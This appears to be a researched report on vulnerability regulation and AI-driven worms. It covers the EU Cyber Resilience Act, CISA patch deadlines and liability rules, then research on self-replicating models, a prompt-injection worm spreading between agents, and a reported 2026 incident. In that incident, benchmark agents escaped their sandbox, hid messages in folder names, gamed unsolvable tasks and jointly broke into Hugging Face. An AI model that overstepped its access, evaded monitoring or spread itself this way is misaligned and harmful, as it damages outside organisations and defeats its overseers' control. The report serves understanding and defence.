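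The EU Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to assess risks, design products securely, provide updates throughout the support period and document their compliance, according to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Importers and distributors will have to check compliance before they sell a product. Organisations that support open-source software without selling it will have lighter duties.

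The CRA requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", subject to the maker's risk assessment. In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) seems to understate this requirement by arguing that the Act demands a process for handling vulnerabilities but doesn't require a maker to fix any particular one before a release. Sistany is right that regulators can't easily tell what a maker knew on the day of release.

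Products already on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from most of these duties unless somebody substantially modifies them, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. The Act would probably cover a new version of the refrigeration controllers that failed in French supermarkets, but it doesn't require the maker to patch the old ones.

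It is hard to measure how much the earlier laws have helped. A manufacturer that changes its passwords for California will probably sell the same model elsewhere, so comparing infection rates between California and other places won't isolate the law's effect. BadBox 2.0 shows one limit of these laws, because a unique password doesn't stop malware installed before the sale, and a regulator will struggle to fine an unbranded manufacturer abroad.

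### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The CRA applies in three stages. Rules for the bodies that assess products took effect on 11 June 2026, makers' reporting duties on 11 September 2026, and most of the rest will apply from 11 December 2027. The reporting duties also cover products that were already on sale. Makers have to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security:

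| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

Makers file these reports through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A national response team receives each report first and forwards it to the other countries where the product is available. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the first version can't accept reports directly from companies' systems. Someone has to type each report into a form in English. A report sent to the wrong country's team may not count.

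Coverage of the September launch describes how the website works but doesn't give the number of reports. That number would be hard to interpret anyway, because a rise could mean more attacks or more makers complying. A better test would be how often a report leads operators elsewhere to act before an attacker reaches them.

Before the Act passed, dozens of security specialists objected to the 24-hour rule in an open letter. They feared that governments would learn of unpatched flaws and might leak them or use them for spying. The final text partly addresses these concerns. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that in exceptional circumstances the authorities may delay passing on a report.

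Makers don't have to report a flaw that they or an honest researcher finds unless there is reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it. A compliance specialist told Sistany that this should encourage early repairs, because a maker that fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it avoids the 24-hour deadline. Sistany accepts that makers will have this incentive but doubts that it will have much effect, because it changes the order in which they fix flaws, not how many their engineers can fix. Makers may also start with the flaws that outsiders are most likely to find and leave deeper ones for later. This is plausible, although a shallow flaw that attackers will soon find may well be the right one to fix first.

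### Patching deadlines for operators

The most specific patching rules for operators apply to American federal agencies. In May 2015 the Department of Homeland Security gave them 30 days to fix critical flaws that its scans found on their Internet-facing systems. Until then they had no deadline, and some took 200 to 300 days, according to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021).

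GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) gives the results for the first four years:

| Year from May | Fixed within 30 days | Median time to fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58% | 16 days |
| 2016 | 87% | 6 days |
| 2017 | 85% | 6 days |
| 2018 | 61% | 11 days |

Officials blamed the drop in the fourth year on a 35-day government shutdown. GAO's figures don't include the period before the order, so they can't show its full effect. In 2019 Chris Krebs, then head of CISA, said the average patching time had fallen from 149 days to 20, according to FedScoop's *Why patch management now takes agencies 20 days instead of 149*. GAO's yearly averages range from 13 to 53 days, so even the worst year was a large improvement if Krebs's starting figure is right.

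In 2021 CISA began the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, or KEV. A flaw enters it only if it has a CVE number, there is credible evidence of an attack, and operators can take action to address it. Each entry has a deadline for that action, which is binding for federal civilian agencies and advisory for everyone else. In the first years agencies usually had one to three weeks, but six months for many older flaws. CISA wanted agencies to concentrate on the flaws attackers had used, which were only about 4 per cent of those published. Attackers used half of these within two days of disclosure, so a two-week deadline was often too late.

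Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley report in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that the share of catalogued flaws that stayed open for 45 days or more fell by 72 per cent at federal agencies. It fell by 31 per cent at state and local governments and infrastructure companies that used CISA's scanning service but had no duty to meet the deadlines. This is probably the best evidence that the legal duty had an effect beyond that of the list itself, which both groups had. But CISA was judging its own programme, and federal agencies may also have had more money and staff.

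The Record's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others* reports that the security company Bitsight scanned more than a million organisations and found a median repair time of 174 days for flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and 621 days for others. The catalogue can't be credited with the whole difference, because operators would hurry to fix flaws under attack anyway. Bitsight also found that federal agencies were 63 per cent more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's repair deadlines. About 40 per cent of the other organisations met them.

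More recent figures are worse. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. According to Qualys, which supplied data for the study, the number of instances to fix grew by 78 per cent, while the median time to close the ones that teams did fix stayed at nine days.

### The three-day rule

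CISA responded to this overload on 10 June 2026 with a directive that speeds up some patches and postpones others. Agencies now sort flaws by four questions:

- Is the affected machine exposed to the Internet?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attacker get partial or full control?

*美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) reports that CISA requires a catalogued flaw on an exposed machine to be fixed within three days, weekends included, if attackers can automate the attack or gain full control. The deadline for other flaws is 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that at one agency CISA examined, about 1 per cent of flaws fell into the three-day group and more than 60 per cent could wait for an upgrade.

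Agencies had 180 days to prepare, so the timelines become compulsory on 7 December 2026 and nobody can yet measure their effect. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can patch in three days. Cloud services approved for federal use must adopt matching rules by the same date, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves them. This should extend the deadlines to some private companies without a new law.

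The 2021 directive had no penalty for missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Still, CISA can see much of what agencies do, because most agencies' systems automatically report their flaws to a central dashboard. The deadline can start running as soon as a flaw appears there. Sistany considers this essential. If a duty begins when an organisation learns of a flaw, the easiest way to comply is to stop looking, unless the regulator has its own record. GAO's audit partly supports this. CISA's scanners couldn't see inside agencies' networks, so it relied on the agencies' own reports for a 2016 order to secure firewalls and similar equipment. The deadline was 45 days, but agencies had dealt with only about half the devices after six months and took about two years to finish. However, many of the devices were old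 and needed replacing, which would have been slow under any supervision.

### The European rules for operators

The EU's NIS2 directive covers public bodies and private companies in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health and digital services. It mostly applies to organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. They must manage their security risks, including those from suppliers, and report significant incidents on a schedule similar to the CRA's, with a first warning within 24 hours. Managers must approve the security measures and can be held liable. Fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

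NIS2 requires organisations to have a way of handling vulnerabilities but sets no patching deadline. That lets a hospital test a patch for longer than a web shop would, but it gives a regulator less to check than the American rule does. National governments had to turn the directive into law by October 2024, but that November the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for not having fully done so.

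### Removing malware from private machines

In early 2021 attackers broke into tens of thousands of servers running Microsoft's email software, Exchange. They left web shells on many of these servers. A web shell is a small program that lets an intruder send commands through a web page. Microsoft released patches on 2 March, but these didn't remove web shells already installed. By April many owners had deleted the web shells, but hundreds of servers in the United States still had them.

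On 9 April a federal court in Texas gave the FBI a warrant to remove the web shells that one group had left. Its agents then:

1. connected to each web shell with the attackers' own password;
2. copied it as evidence;
3. sent it a command that made the server delete it.

The FBI did not install Microsoft's patch or look for other malware, so the owners still had to do both. It notified them afterwards by email or through their Internet providers. The warrant relied on a court rule, changed in 2016, that lets one judge approve a search of damaged computers in many districts.

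Critics objected that the government had entered and changed private computers without asking the owners. Asking first would have been slow, and some owners had ignored weeks of public warnings. A judge reviewed the plan in advance, but the owners could not challenge it until it was over. The operation was easier to defend because the FBI deleted only one known file. A warrant that let agents patch machines or search them for other malware would need stronger reasons.

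Safety is the other concern. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Its search for machines to repair produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including the US Navy's. The FBI's command was safer because it didn't spread and affected only servers that agents had identified. But even a small change can crash a machine that runs a factory or a medical device, and the FBI can't test its command on every system. It seems reasonable to allow such operations when the change is narrow, a judge approves it and the owners are told promptly. These operations will rarely stop a fast worm, though, since Code Red spread in only fourteen hours.

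### Liability for insecure software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for defective software, including programs sold without a device. Regulators can also fine makers, but those fines don't compensate the people harmed. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for national governments to put it into law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

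A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. A maker can also be liable for failing to supply a security update, even if an attacker directly caused the harm. Free software that people develop outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product is responsible for the result.

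The main argument for liability is that it makes the party who can fix a flaw pay for leaving it unfixed. Sistany points out that a record that a maker knew of a flaw, rated it and put off the repair would be unusually good evidence in court. Companies would then have a reason to fix flaws that nobody has attacked yet.

The new directive makes manufacturers liable for only some kinds of damage. Individuals can claim for injury, damage to private property and lost personal data. Companies can't claim, and no one can recover lost business under it. Suppose unique passwords would cost a camera maker €1 per device, while weak ones cost the owner €0.50 on average and outsiders €4. If the maker has to pay only for the owner's loss, it saves money by keeping the weak passwords. The directive would not cover most of the kinds of damage that Mirai and NotPetya caused.

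Opponents of extending liability further have several good arguments. Every large program has flaws, as the 100,000 published in 2026 show, so a maker liable for all of them would owe damages no matter how careful it had been. Operators share the blame when they ignore a patch, as many did before WannaCry, and the directive lets courts reduce compensation for people who carelessly failed to update. Anderson and Moore warned that makers might also be unable to insure against the claims from a worm. If written records of known flaws help claimants, some makers will keep fewer records or search less thoroughly for flaws.

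These arguments are strongest against liability for every flaw and much weaker against liability for avoidable failures, such as a password shared by a million cameras or a refusal to patch a flaw that attackers are using. A law could define such failures and protect makers that search for flaws and fix them within a set time.

### Whether regulation comes too late

Critics of regulation can point to the Mirai botnet, which shrank from 600,000 devices in November 2016 to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017, before any of the three product laws existed. The CRA's main duties will begin more than eleven years after the outbreak. No legislature will write a law during a worm attack, and laws that name specific technologies can be out of date by the time they take effect.

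But as with standards, a rule passed after one outbreak can still protect devices sold before the next if it targets a lasting weakness such as factory passwords. Legislatures can let an agency revise rules that go out of date faster. CISA and its parent department have changed the federal patching deadlines three times since 2015, most recently about a week after a presidential order on AI security.

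Governments can act quickly when they already have the legal powers they need. Congress had authorised emergency orders to federal agencies in 2015, so in March 2021 CISA could order them to patch or disconnect their Exchange servers one day after Microsoft released its fixes. CISA had no such power over the companies and local governments whose servers the FBI was still cleaning in April. Congress would have to pass a new law before an outbreak for CISA to have this authority over hospitals or power companies in time.

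## Worms driven by AI models

When the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to patch their Exchange servers in 2021, it could name the flaws attackers were using. Patching deadlines and public warnings depend on such knowledge, which is less useful against a worm that uses an AI model to choose and adapt its attack on each machine. Such a worm could enter one computer through an old software flaw and the next with a guessed password.

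### How an AI model changes a worm

WannaCry used an exploit that its creators had chosen in advance, which did not work on patched Windows machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this preset approach "encoded logic" and contrasts it with "generated logic", in which a language model examines the target, works out an attack and tries something else if the attack fails.

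Suppose a machine has three weaknesses, and a worm has an independent 40 per cent chance of getting in through each. If a conventional worm can use only one of them, patching that flaw reduces its chance from 40 per cent to zero. A worm that can try all three has a 78 per cent chance, and patching one flaw reduces this only to 64 per cent, so a single patch helps but does not end the outbreak.

The worm needs somewhere to run its model, which is far larger than ordinary malware. There are three main possibilities:

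| Where the model runs | What the worm needs | How defenders could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| On every infected machine | Enough memory and computing power on each | Clean or disconnect every machine |
| On a few powerful infected machines that serve the rest | Machines with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models | Disconnect all the powerful machines |
| On a commercial AI service | Stolen accounts or money | Have the AI company close the accounts |

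An AI company can refuse requests or close accounts only if the worm uses its service. Once a worm has a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the company that made the model can't switch that copy off.

### The Toronto prototype

In June 2026 Guan and colleagues, led from the University of Toronto, described a working prototype worm that used the second arrangement. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installed a copy of its model there. Copies of the worm on weaker devices sent their queries to these machines.

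The team tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices, all with common weaknesses that the team had planted. The worm ran 15 times without human help, for seven days each time. On average, it identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain of copies had seven generations.

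Guan and colleagues say the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent. They seem to have divided 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities instead. The worm also had a week to retry after failures, so neither percentage is its chance of success in a single attempt.

The prototype was slow by the standards of earlier worms. It grew from one copy to about 21 in a week, doubling every 1.6 days on average, compared with every 76 minutes for the Mirai botnet. It may have spread faster at first and slowed down as it ran out of easy targets.

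The model was small enough to run on one GPU. Earlier evaluations had found such models too weak for this kind of attack, but Guan and colleagues argue that the models mainly lacked specialised knowledge. The "harness", the software that gives the model tools and keeps its notes, supplied that knowledge when the model needed it. A safety test of the model alone could therefore seriously underestimate what the model can do with a harness.

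The worm also read published advisories and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended. Response teams write advisories to help operators, but a worm could now use them too. Three successes on a test network don't show how often this would work elsewhere.

The planted flaws probably made the network easier to attack than a well-run company's. But the team deliberately left out ways to hide the worm, which a criminal would presumably add. The paper was still under peer review when it came out, and the team withheld parts of the design to avoid helping attackers. Withholding them was sensible, but it makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

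### Copying a model to another machine

In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the separate skills needed for replication, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's parameters. They found that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they showed many of the skills.

In May 2026 researchers at Palisade Research reported tests of the whole sequence. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, gave an AI agent one machine and told it to break into another through a vulnerable web application. The agent then had to copy a model and its supporting software to the second machine and start it. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. These are some of the results, leaving out attempts in which the model refused to take part:

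| Attacking model | Model it copied | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
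| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The rise from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months is too large to be due to chance, even with so few attempts. Claude and GPT had no access to their own parameters, so they installed Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of copying themselves. The best result for a model that copied itself was 33 per cent.

Counting refusals as failures lowers GPT-5.4's success rate from 33 to 15 per cent, and that of the larger Qwen model from 19 to 7 per cent. Refusals offer much less protection with open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that nobody has found a robust way to stop them from doing so.

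Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could continue the attack. After a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each of the three targets had a different flaw.

That was one successful chain, and a worm grows only if each copy produces more than one successor on average. In separate tests, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts on the second target and 6 per cent on the third. At 6 per cent, each copy would have to attack at least 17 suitable machines for the worm to grow. The targets were also easy, with one flaw each and no further defences. The open-weight models ran on expensive data-centre GPUs.

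According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have both given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic no longer lists it among the abilities that trigger a certain level of safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't delay a release. The Palisade results are a good reason to reconsider those decisions.

### A worm made of text

A worm can also spread between AI agents without copying a model, because the agents it infects already have one. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, demonstrated this on OpenClaw, free software for running a personal AI agent that had more than 40,000 active installations. The agents can run commands on their owners' machines and exchange messages with other agents. The worm is a piece of text that works in three steps:

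1. A message or an add-on persuades an agent to copy the text into its file of standing instructions.
2. The agent reads the file whenever it restarts and carries out the instructions.
3. It passes the text on to other agents it meets in shared chats.

AgentWorm spreads without human action, but it is only loosely an AI-driven worm because it doesn't plan a new attack for each machine. It exploits a weakness that is hard to patch. The model receives the agent owner's instructions and strangers' messages as one stream of text and can't reliably identify which instructions to follow.

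Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials with five models, three ways of delivering the text and three kinds of harmful instruction. The attack succeeded in 63 per cent of all trials and in 82 per cent of those that used an infected add-on. At the 63 per cent rate, an infected agent that meets two others infects 1.26 of them on average, enough for the worm to grow. In the tests, though, chains of infection reached at most five steps, mainly because models garbled the text as they passed it on.

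OpenClaw's built-in sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the machine, stopped the attack completely, but users had to configure it themselves. Zhang and colleagues examined published configurations and reported in one place that none had the important controls switched on, and in another that almost none did. People who publish their configurations may not be typical users, but this looks like the mistake Microsoft made with the Windows XP firewall, and OpenClaw's developers could correct it by changing the default.

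### Anthropic's TV boxes

Large models need expensive hardware, which limits where a worm that carries one can run. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman suggested in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models could be months away from replicating on cheap household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes.

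They tested the parts of this separately:

- **Running a model on weak devices.** They bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each and divided one of Google's open-weight models among them. According to Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026), it produced 0.39 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. At that speed, a plan of 500 tokens takes 21 minutes.
- **Setting up a model on unfamiliar devices.** A Qwen model with nine billion parameters managed to get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. When each copy left notes for the next, the success rate rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent.
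- **Spreading through a network.** GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, had to spread through eight simulated Android devices with an unprotected administration port. It reached all eight in four of five runs.

In the last test, GLM-5.2, the model capable of the attack, ran on a separate server because it was too large for the devices. It installed a small model from Meta on each device. The models that fit on the devices still made too many mistakes when they had to combine all the steps.

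Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close. They extrapolated small models' past improvement on an index of general ability and estimated that a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and that small replicators "may be possible soon after". But they call the index only an approximate guide. Two models with the same general score can differ a lot in how well they break into a device or recover from an error, so the date is best read as a rough guess.

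### How far and how fast it could spread

Zhou and Freeman used Kimwolf, a conventional botnet made up mostly of off-brand Android TV boxes, to estimate how far such a worm could reach. Kimwolf had more than two million devices at its peak, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). Some of these boxes left the factory with an unprotected debugging port, as Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* explains.

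A network the size of Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies of the model, or one for every 15 boxes. Together they would have at most the computing power of about 40 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre GPU. But a botnet doesn't need much computing power to do harm. If each device sent two or three megabits per second, as Mirai's probably did, two million would produce at least six times as much traffic as the 2016 attack on Brian Krebs's website. Kimwolf could do this without AI. The model would mainly let the botnet find new victims and keep running without a human operator or a central server.

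Going from one device to two million takes about 21 doublings. If the number doubles every two days, that is 42 days, or six weeks. The two-day figure is an assumption, since Zhou and Freeman say only that the doubling time may be "days". Centrum.cz reports that preparing a new copy took 28 to 51 hours with the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours with the larger one. The time to reach two million devices then depends on the model and on how often attempts fail:

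| Assumption | Time to two million devices |
|---|---|
| The number doubles every two days | 42 days |
| Smaller model, one copy per device | 25 to 45 days |
| Larger model, one copy per 15 devices | 50 to 106 days |
| One attempt every two days, half of which fail | 72 days |

All four estimates are optimistic for the attacker. They assume that the worm finds targets immediately, that vulnerable devices don't run out and that nobody removes it.

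At this speed, defenders have time to act. If they notice the worm when it has infected 20,000 devices, 1 per cent of the eventual total, they have about 13 days before it reaches two million. At Slammer's doubling time of about 8.5 seconds, the same growth would take less than a minute. Defenders could also stop the slower worm's growth by cleaning or disconnecting half of the infected devices every two days.

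Getting owners to clean infected machines would still be difficult, because the Conficker Working Group had years and couldn't get millions of them to do it. Anthropic suggests that Internet providers notify customers with infected devices and limit them to a short list of safe websites, which Engadget says worked very well against Mirai. In the 2007 interviews, some providers reported paying $18 for an outgoing call. At that rate, telephoning two million customers would cost $36 million. This is small compared with the damage from a major worm, but providers would pay it mostly to protect other people.

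TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* explains that an AI worm cannot both spread quickly and stay hidden, because sending several gigabytes to each new device produces noticeable traffic. To detect such a worm, a provider could watch for TV boxes that suddenly start exchanging large files with one another.

### Doubts about the experiments

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Anthropic's post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He said running a small model on cheap TVs was not a security crisis. Anthropic does have an interest in the subject, since it sells closed models and could benefit if people came to see open-weight models as dangerous. It also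 filed to sell shares to the public soon after the post.

Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who helped write the main study of Mirai, told Engadget that the break-in Anthropic tested was trivial and that the network was only simulated. He also objected to the term self-replication, because a worm copies all of itself to each machine, whereas Anthropic had split a model among many. He thought a real AI botnet would more likely install a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. In his view, AI would mainly automate work that botnet authors already do by hand, such as adapting malware to a new type of device.

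In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, a security specialist responding to the Palisade tests also objected that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources to replicate itself. This is convincing for the largest models but less so for small ones. A model with nine billion parameters can be compressed to about 4.5 gigabytes, which takes half an hour to send at 20 megabits per second. That is a minor delay compared with the days Anthropic's models needed to set up each copy.

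Other experts took the warning more seriously. Canal said he would have expected to worry about this in the summer of 2027 and that Anthropic might have better information. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told AFP that the findings were unsurprising and matched other recent work, but that nobody had independently verified them. He considered human criminals using AI the bigger threat for now. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Geo News that the likelihood of such an outbreak was "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

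Martin's charge seems fair when applied to some of Anthropic's public claims. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet within a year. A simulated network of eight unprotected devices is very weak evidence for that. The charge is less convincing when applied to the measurements, because the Toronto and Palisade teams found similar abilities in separate experiments.

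All four teams worked in controlled environments. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic stressed it had not shown an autonomous AI spreading across real household devices. The AI system that Google described in November attacked real websites, but it ran on its operator's server and didn't copy itself.

### AI help with conventional worms

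AI can also make worms more dangerous if somebody uses it to write an exploit and then builds an ordinary worm around that exploit. A single patch could block the exploit, but the worm could spread in minutes or hours because it wouldn't have to carry a model. Halstead and Righetti studied this danger for GovAI. It is probably the greater one in the near term, since conventional worms have already caused billions of dollars in damage.

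Halstead and Righetti think the main bottleneck in building a destructive worm is elite exploits, the kind that brokers buy for up to $9 million. Developing one is much harder than the rest of the work, often by a factor of ten or more. WannaCry and NotPetya support this view, because both appeared within two months of the leak of the exploits they used. Many people may also be willing to launch such attacks. Individual hackers regularly released large worms between 1998 and 2005, until better security made it too difficult for most of them.

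Their risk model combines how many attackers could build a destructive worm, how many would want to, and how much damage it would do. They compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which it enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to develop an elite exploit. In the second world, the expected annual damage from the first major worm is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion higher. Expected damage is the cost of an attack multiplied by its probability, so if the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm rises from 5 to 15 per cent, expected damage rises by $1 billion.

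Halstead and Righetti also worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). The typical respondent thought a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 would be about three times as likely if AI gave hackers this ability. Estimates of total yearly damage also rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

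Only 17 to 21 people responded in each round, so these figures are at most a rough guide to the size of the risk. Respondents also disagreed about how willing governments would be to launch such worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. The estimates apply only if anyone can download the AI model and use it without safeguards, which was not true of Mythos when Halstead and Righetti wrote.

The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, when the best models were good at finding vulnerabilities but weak at turning them into exploits. The median expert thought AI would give hackers this ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster said 2029. Mythos then proved much better at developing exploits, so Halstead and Righetti say both forecasts "now appear conservative". They think a freely available version of Mythos without safeguards might already be enough, though they had not studied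 its exploits in depth. Their judgement seems reasonable, but nobody has tested it directly. That would require giving moderately skilled hackers such a model for three months and counting how many develop an elite exploit.

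## How quickly the AI incidents of 2026 were noticed and reported

The laboratory worms show what AI models can do on a test network, but not how long people would take to notice a real outbreak. The closest evidence on that comes from 2026, when AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers, mostly while the agents' developers were testing or training them.

These incidents are useful mainly for measuring how quickly people noticed and reported them, because none was a self-spreading outbreak. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) compares the best-known one with the Morris worm. The two are similar in that neither Morris nor OpenAI seems to have intended any damage. However, Morris's worm copied itself onto each new machine and attacked from there, while OpenAI's agents kept running on OpenAI's computers and sent commands to the machines they had broken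 into.

| Incident | Event | AI company noticed | Victim or government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI's agent) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | Tests from April | By 30 July | – | 30 July |
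| Google's test | May | By about 19 September | – | About 19 September, after a press report |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test the models' full abilities. The models had no direct Internet access, but they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a program made by JFrog.

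OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat:

1. On 8 July they reached the Internet through a flaw in Artifactory. They also began leaving one another messages there, written into the names of folders.
2. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on this message board.
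3. Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's own servers reveal passwords and keys. About eleven hours later, an agent ran its first command on one of those servers.
4. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one part of a server to having administrator access to several groups of machines.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, of the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

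Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without OpenAI's help. The attack ran over a weekend, and an AI system that sorts security alerts flagged it, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By Thursday 16 July, three days after the attack ended, the company had closed the flaws, replaced stolen credentials, told law enforcement and published a notice. This seems fast for a company that didn't know who had attacked it.

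In its investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed more than 17,000 events in hours, work that it says would usually take days.

### The warnings before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the Internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages, but those on call advised that the test could continue.

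On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded Artifactory and made it unavailable, staff discovered that the agents had also taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the program offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and told JFrog about the flaw the next day. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the Internet just after midnight Universal Time on 8 July.

The alarm came on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Staff had the evidence and could have stopped the test, but they judged that they didn't need to. The managers in charge of incident response also didn't understand in early July that the agents were working together. A faster alarm would have made little difference without a rule for when to stop the test.

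This account of the warnings comes only from OpenAI. OpenAI also set the scope of the outside investigation, which did not cover the May incidents or OpenAI's response. The account is believable because it reflects poorly on the company, but outsiders can't check whether it is complete.

### Tracing the attack to OpenAI

OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

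Two days later an alarm went off about separate activity, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alarm. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server while investigating.

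OpenAI had records of what its agents had done but didn't know there was a victim, while Hugging Face knew about the intrusion but not who was behind it. If the two companies had compared technical details on 17 July, they might have saved three days, depending on when Hugging Face found the server's address.

Only OpenAI could shut down the agents. Hugging Face could remove them from its machines and fix the flaws they had used, but it couldn't stop them from trying again. The attack began to wind down when many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, a week before OpenAI's alarm. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended at once.

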